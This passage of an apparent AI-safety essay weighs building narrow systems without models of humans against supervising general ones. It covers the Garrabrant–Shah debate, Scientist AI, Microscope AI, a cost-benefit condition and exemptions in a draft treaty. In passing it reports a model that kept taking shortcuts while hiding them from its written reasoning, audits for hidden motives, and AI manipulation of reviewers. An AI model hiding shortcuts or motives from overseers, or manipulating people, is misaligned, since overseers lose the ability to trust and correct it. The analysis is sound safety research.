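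Hubinger suggests two possible ways around the problem. Developers could focus on technology that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer), though he is unsure whether this is possible or would help. Alternatively, the wealth and technology from a STEM AI could give its owners enough of a lead to invest heavily in aligning other systems before anyone overtook them, provided they chose to use the lead that way.

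A STEM AI would also be bad at explaining its results. Explaining a proof requires knowing what readers already understand and where they will get lost, which is hard even for general models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that mathematicians found many AI-written papers almost impenetrable. OpenAI described its late-October manuscripts as a form of raw research data and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. A system with no model of its readers might supply only the formal proof and leave all the explanation to people.

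Developers could have a second, weaker language model read the proof and explain it. The stronger system would still have no model of humans, as long as nothing the second model wrote reached it. A clear explanation would not be evidence that the proof establishes what readers wanted proved.

### Stating the problem

People leave out most of the details when they instruct a language model. *Scientific American* described the solution of the unit-distance problem as the result of "a straightforward query to a chatbot". A system that doesn't know what people usually want needs all the details. Kumar and Garrabrant use the term *specification problem* for the difficulty of describing the behaviour one wants, and only that behaviour, in a complicated domain. They want people, or systems without human models, to turn tasks into precise problems that don't depend on humans.

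Pure mathematics is the easiest case. The claim that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis can be stated in one line: for every ε > 0, some algorithm decides 3-SAT in at most 2^(εn) steps once n is large enough. But when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the bulk release in October, nobody had yet compared the results' formal statements with the original problems, although 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean.

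Two versions of the same work can also differ. Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Comparing statements takes much less work than checking a proof of hundreds of pages, so this part of the burden is small for mathematics.

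Engineering is much harder to specify. Suppose a company asks a narrow system to "design a good battery" for a family car. The engineers might start with energy per kilogram. If a reaction moves one electron at V volts, and the chemicals involved weigh M grams per mole, the most energy it can supply, in watt-hours per kilogram, is

e = 96,485 × V / (3.6 × M)

Lithium reacting with fluorine gives about 6.1 volts, and the product weighs 25.9 grams per mole, so e is about 6,300. That is more than twenty times what the cells in an electric car store. It is also a terrible answer, because fluorine is a poisonous gas that attacks almost everything it touches, and nobody knows how to make a practical rechargeable cell from it. The engineers therefore add requirements, and the system keeps finding designs that satisfy them without being any good:

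| Requirement added | A design that meets it | What the engineers forgot |
|---|---|---|
| Solid materials, and 80% of capacity left after 1,000 charges | A cell that takes 20 hours to charge | Charging speed |
| Charges in 30 minutes | A cell that works only at room temperature | Winter |
| Works from −20 °C to 45 °C | A cell that swells enough to crack its case | Space inside the pack |
| Swells by less than 5% | A cell that burns when a crash punctures it | Accidents |
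| Doesn't burn when punctured | A cell that needs a metal from a single mine | Supply |

A language model would probably have inferred most of these requirements from the words "family car". An optimiser may not keep a quantity at a sensible value if nobody has specified it. If 40 requirements matter and the engineers have an independent 95% chance of remembering each one, they will produce a complete list only 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13% of the time.

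Even with a complete list, the system needs a way to score its designs. If it uses a simulation, it will tend to pick designs whose quality the simulation overestimates. If the simulation's errors and the designs' true quality both follow bell curves with the same spread, then on average half of the winning design's apparent advantage over a typical design will be error. The engineers have to build and test the leading candidates, correct the simulation and start again.

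Each correction also reveals a little about the engineers, as rejected designs do, but a list of battery requirements reveals far less about people than a language model's training text does.

Engineers could get help with the list of requirements from a language model weaker than the narrow system. The language model would suggest requirements, the engineers would check them, and the narrow system would receive only the formulas. This departs from what Kumar and Garrabrant asked for, because a system with human models would do part of the work of turning a vague wish into a correct specification, but it would keep those models out of the more powerful system. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that explicit objectives are fragile, and that it is hard to see how to automate that work without modelling humans somewhere.

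They also raise a broader version of the same problem. Even if developers had a system that could prove any theorem or build any object atom by atom, they would still have to decide what to ask for, and giving everyone access to it would not obviously produce a future that people wanted. A general model might help them think this through, whereas a system without human models could only carry out their decisions.

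## Is it safer to avoid human models or to supervise systems that have them?

A developer who allows a system to model humans can use human judgement throughout training, correcting bad steps in the system's reasoning as well as wrong answers. Garrabrant and Shah spent most of their 2021 conversation discussing whether such supervision protects people better than avoiding human models does.

### What process feedback gives away

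Garrabrant thought that most plans for AI safety resembled one of two proposals. In *iterated distillation and amplification* (IDA), proposed by Christiano, an AI learns from human experts who have AI helpers, and the improved AI then helps the experts with harder problems. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed in 2016 by Stuart Russell and three colleagues, the AI starts out unsure of its goal and learns it from a person who knows it. Russell's proposal requires a model of that person by design, so the two men argued mainly about IDA.

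Shah first claimed that how much a system learns about people depends on the task and hardly at all on the source of the feedback, so developers could use IDA to build an extremely capable physics system that knew little about humans. Garrabrant replied that IDA always requires more from people than physics. If people could solve differential equations by an instinct they couldn't write down as code, an AI might learn very little about people by copying that instinct. But in IDA people also oversee the system, and he thought the AI would learn much of what is distinctively human from that oversight.

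Shah restated this as a claim about feedback. Feedback on results can be nearly independent of humans; for example, a solution to an equation is either right or wrong. But feedback on the process depends on who is judging, unless there is a correct way to assess reasoning that doesn't depend on humans, and there doesn't seem to be one. Garrabrant endorsed this version, at least for the moment. Developers could run IDA using feedback on results alone, but both agreed that this would defeat most of its purpose.

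Humans may be able to supervise a system without teaching it much about themselves. Garrabrant suspected that neither of them had given IDA its best defence, because it should work almost as well if well-intentioned aliens replaced the humans. If overseers followed a strict enough procedure, their feedback would reveal the procedure and little about them. An audience member warned that people leak information in other ways, even when they are only solving equations. Human feedback is also valuable for judgements such as whether a research idea is promising, and probably nobody could write down a procedure for making those.

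### Two risks that are hard to compare

Without process feedback, a system has to discover how to reason by trial and error. Garrabrant compared this to running an evolution, which might produce reasoning so alien that nobody could follow it. Process feedback should make the reasoning more familiar, but supervisors can then no longer treat every thought about people as a reason to stop the system.

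Experiments described earlier give some support to both worries. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model only for passing two simple tests, its programs became more tangled and harder for people to check. Google's Gemini 4 Argon safety report describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also covered the model's written reasoning. The model kept taking shortcuts but mentioned them less often. The penalty was a crude form of process feedback, and a careful human judge might have done better. Neither experiment compared the two kinds of training on the same task.

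Garrabrant first guessed that learning to reason without human guidance might be less dangerous in a technical domain, because supervisors could draw a thick line between good and bad thoughts. When Shah described the danger as giving the system no feedback on its process, Garrabrant conceded that this might clearly be the larger risk. He ended up unsure which was worse on average and argued for studying both.

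Research into avoiding human models can reduce risk even if that approach looks no safer on average than supervision. Suppose supervised systems carry a 30% risk of catastrophe, and systems without human models carry either 10% or 50%, with equal probability, so both average 30%. If research can establish which figure is right before anyone builds the system, developers can avoid human models when the risk of doing so is 10% and use supervision otherwise. The average risk then falls to 20%.

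Shah was fairly comfortable with the risks of supervision. He expected a supervised system to learn something about people, but he also expected the oversight to be good enough to stop it from manipulating them. This oversight would combine several methods, including training on deliberately difficult cases, searching the network for concepts such as deception, and examining what the system would have done in other circumstances. He thought a restricted system would be safer if it was only somewhat more capable than people, but not if it was far more capable.

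He was also slightly more pessimistic than Garrabrant about whether a system could do science without human models, whether that science would be enough to secure the future, and whether the approach would be much safer. Considering the whole plan, he said IDA was more than two orders of magnitude more likely to work. Taken literally, this puts the restricted plan's chance of success below 1%, since IDA's chance can't exceed 100%.

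Shah conceded the point about process feedback, which made him a little more interested in avoiding human models, but he still wouldn't put resources into it. He wanted developers to favour physics and engineering over sales and marketing, but he thought this was a choice about what to build and needed little technical research. He wanted the research to go into oversight. Garrabrant wanted some of the research to go into systems without human models, because far fewer people were working on them and he didn't think any existing plan was likely to work.

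Garrabrant and Shah's disagreement depends heavily on how well supervisors can recognise a bad purpose. Garrabrant saw no hope of their doing so. Anthropic's auditor later found a hidden motive in 12–15% of its attempts, which is better than Garrabrant expected, but supervisors would need to do far better to justify Shah's confidence.

### Christiano's objection and the case for a second barrier

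Shah had already raised a different objection in 2019, in comments on Kumar and Garrabrant's post. Picking out a useful behaviour from everything an AI could do takes information about what people want. Each bit halves the possibilities, so twenty bits narrow a million possible behaviours to about one. A system built with less of this information will be less useful, so somebody else will probably build a more useful one.

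On Shah's account, avoiding human models therefore matters only if something prevents this, such as strong global coordination, or a single developer getting far ahead and using a restricted system to stop everyone else. In the second case, people would have to devise the plan themselves, because a system without human models couldn't predict how society would respond.

Christiano set a similar condition in his comment on Arbital's behaviorist genie entry. He thought the idea would become relevant only if the world, or a group that had taken it over, was very well coordinated and all reasonable approaches to controlling AI had failed. He would leave it until researchers ran out of urgent things to think about. He also doubted that people would accept so large a loss of usefulness, and thought that a system that became dangerous only when it started thinking about people must already have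 a serious fault.

The best reply is that developers won't know whether they have avoided such a fault. Let f be the chance that their main safeguards fail badly enough to cause a catastrophe, c the chance that the system really has no human model, and s the share of those catastrophes that its absence would prevent. Then

P(catastrophe) = f(1 − cs)

If f = 10%, c = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the risk falls to 5.5%. The second barrier would add nothing if f were zero, but nobody has grounds to be certain that it is.

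In these terms, Christiano's point about a serious fault is that s is small. If a faulty system would cause a catastrophe anyway, perhaps by breaking into computers, s might be 0.1, and the risk would fall only to 9.1%. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about bugs is a reason to expect a larger s, because some of the worst outcomes require detailed information about people. The Arbital entry takes a position between these. It describes the restriction as one of fairly few that might make an AI safer while leaving it capable of game-changing achievements, but says most of the other safety work would still be needed.

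Christiano's argument about timing is weaker, because researchers who start work on a second barrier only after everything else has failed may not have time to build it.

### Other things developers could restrict

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose restricting an AI's goals without restricting its knowledge of people. Their design, *Scientist AI*, explains and predicts events but does not try to bring any of them about. They argue that a system can model agents such as humans without being an agent. Hubinger suggested that modelling agents makes a system more likely to become an agent. Both could be right, since a system that models people without acquiring goals may be possible but hard to produce.

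Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how developers would try to produce it:

1. Convert the training text into statements that separate facts from claims. A measurement counts as a fact, while an opinion becomes "Author A wrote X".
2. Train a network to estimate the probability that any statement is true, given the whole dataset.
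3. Never reward the network for what its predictions cause once people use them, and never choose between versions of it on that basis.
4. Before releasing an answer, have the network estimate the chance that releasing it would cause a specified harm, and withhold the answer if that chance is too high.

The first step is meant to stop the network from adopting the goals it reads about. A threat in the training text becomes evidence about the person who made it. The third step addresses manipulation that can arise through selection even when human models are kept out.

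The safety argument ends in a bound:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group when the possible networks are grouped by training error, before training favours some networks over others. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious deception would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such errors. They support these claims with arguments, not measurements, and they specify what the first step must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it.

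The bound also does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, or any agent that someone builds around the predictor. This matters for manipulation because the predictor would contain a great deal of information about people. If someone asked which of two reports a reviewer was more likely to approve, an honest answer would help them mislead the reviewer, unless the fourth step caught it.

*Microscope AI*, an idea of Olah's that Hubinger's 2020 overview also covers, restricts how people use the system. Developers train a network to predict some body of data, then study what it has learned instead of acting on its outputs. The work in which grandmasters studied concepts from AlphaZero was a small step in this direction. Microscope AI requires more from interpretability than STEM AI does, because people have to understand the network's ideas well enough to use them. But an incomplete list of the network's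 features does much less harm here, since it only limits what people can learn, whereas it would undermine a claim that human models are absent.

| Approach | What developers restrict | What has to work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM AI | Knowledge of people and the outside world | A check that this knowledge is absent or unused | Rules out many tasks |
| Scientist AI | Goals | Training that never rewards effects on the world | People can still build agents from it |
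| Microscope AI | Use of the system's outputs | Interpretability that people can learn from | Slow, because people do the remaining work |
| Supervised general system | Behaviour and reasoning | Supervisors who notice bad reasoning | Teaches the system about its supervisors |

Developers can combine the two approaches. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI and partly independent controls on the surrounding system as complementary. Bengio and colleagues also list narrow knowledge as a separate precaution, alongside limiting what an AI can do and how far ahead it can plan. A Scientist AI that had learned only from measurements of materials would have two protections that might fail for different reasons. Combining STEM AI with close supervision is harder, because process feedback would bring in the information about people that developers were trying to keep out.

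### When the restriction pays

A developer choosing between a restricted system and an unrestricted one can compare the expected harm avoided with the cost. The restriction pays if

c × s × r × H > B + K

Here r is the chance that an unrestricted system would cause a disaster by manipulating people despite its other safeguards, and H is the harm from such a disaster. When the check finds no human model, c is the chance that it is right, and s is the share of r that the model's absence removes. B is the benefit lost, and K is the expected increase in harm from unrestricted rivals who gain ground.

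The following numbers are invented, and harms and benefits are measured in the same arbitrary units. The materials system learns from measurements, while the research assistant has to read papers and work with people.

| | Materials system | General research assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the check is right, c | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Share of manipulation risk removed, s | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Manipulation risk, r | 2% | 5% |
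| Harm, H | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Expected harm avoided** | **9** | **7.5** |
| Lost benefit, B | 2 | 40 |
| Extra harm from rivals, K | 1 | 10 |
| **Total cost** | **3** | **50** |

The restriction is worthwhile for the materials system but far from worthwhile for the assistant, even though the assistant is more dangerous. It would be worthwhile for the assistant only if r were above 33%, compared with about 0.7% for the materials system. If c were 0.3 for the materials system as well, the restriction's benefits would only equal its drawbacks. A c of 0.9 is reasonable only if the training data already make a human model unlikely or the audit detects nearly all human models.

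The condition leaves out Garrabrant's other risk, which is that unchecked reasoning may cause disasters if avoiding human models means giving up process feedback. For the materials system, the restriction is better by 6 units, so an increase of 0.6 percentage points in the chance of an equally harmful disaster would cancel the gain.

Someone who thinks that human extinction is at stake might expect a much larger H to settle the matter. It doesn't, because a rival's system could cause the same disaster. K is then roughly k × H, where k is the increase in the chance that a rival causes one. As H grows, B becomes unimportant and the condition approaches

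c × s × r > k

For the assistant, the left side is 0.75% and k is 1%, so the restriction still fails no matter how large H is. For the materials system, the left side is 0.9% and k is 0.1%. When the stakes are very high, the decision therefore depends mostly on whether anyone can restrain the rivals.

### Exemptions in a draft treaty

An international agreement could reduce k by restraining everyone at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains MIRI's full draft of such an agreement, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. In a shorter version under the same title, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such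 an agreement.

The draft limits the amount of computation that developers may use to train an AI, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers need approval and accept monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The draft's exemptions for some AI activities do not depend on whether a system models people. A technical body could exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft also permits and encourages research on specialised systems for fields such as drug discovery and materials science, provided that the research "does not advance general cognitive capabilities".

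Adding a general ban on human models to a treaty would be a mistake. The ban would cover self-driving cars, which have to predict whether a pedestrian will step into the road. It would also cover Maia-2, a chess network that predicts players' blunders, although Maia-2 is not a step towards superintelligence. The treaty would need a narrower test of whether a system models the people who operate, review or inspect it.

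Small specialised systems probably don't need even that check, because the limit on computation already restricts what they can become. The case for a check is much stronger for systems exempt from that limit. A medical system trained with 10²⁵ FLOP on research papers could learn a great deal about people and about the world outside medicine, whatever its developers called it. Developers would also have a strong incentive to describe a general system as a medical one.

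Interpretability would be a poor basis for granting such an exemption, because rival governments would have to agree on what an inconclusive audit meant. The draft limits computation as a substitute for limiting what an AI can do, since nobody can reliably predict capabilities before training. For human models, the nearest measurable substitute is the training data.

The draft already requires developers to report all their training code and data before any monitored run, and to hand over copies of the model on request. The technical body could refuse to exempt a system that learned from unrestricted human text, and could use probes and retraining tests on the copies to look for anything the data review missed. It would have to repeat those tests whenever the developer retrained the system or gave it new tools.
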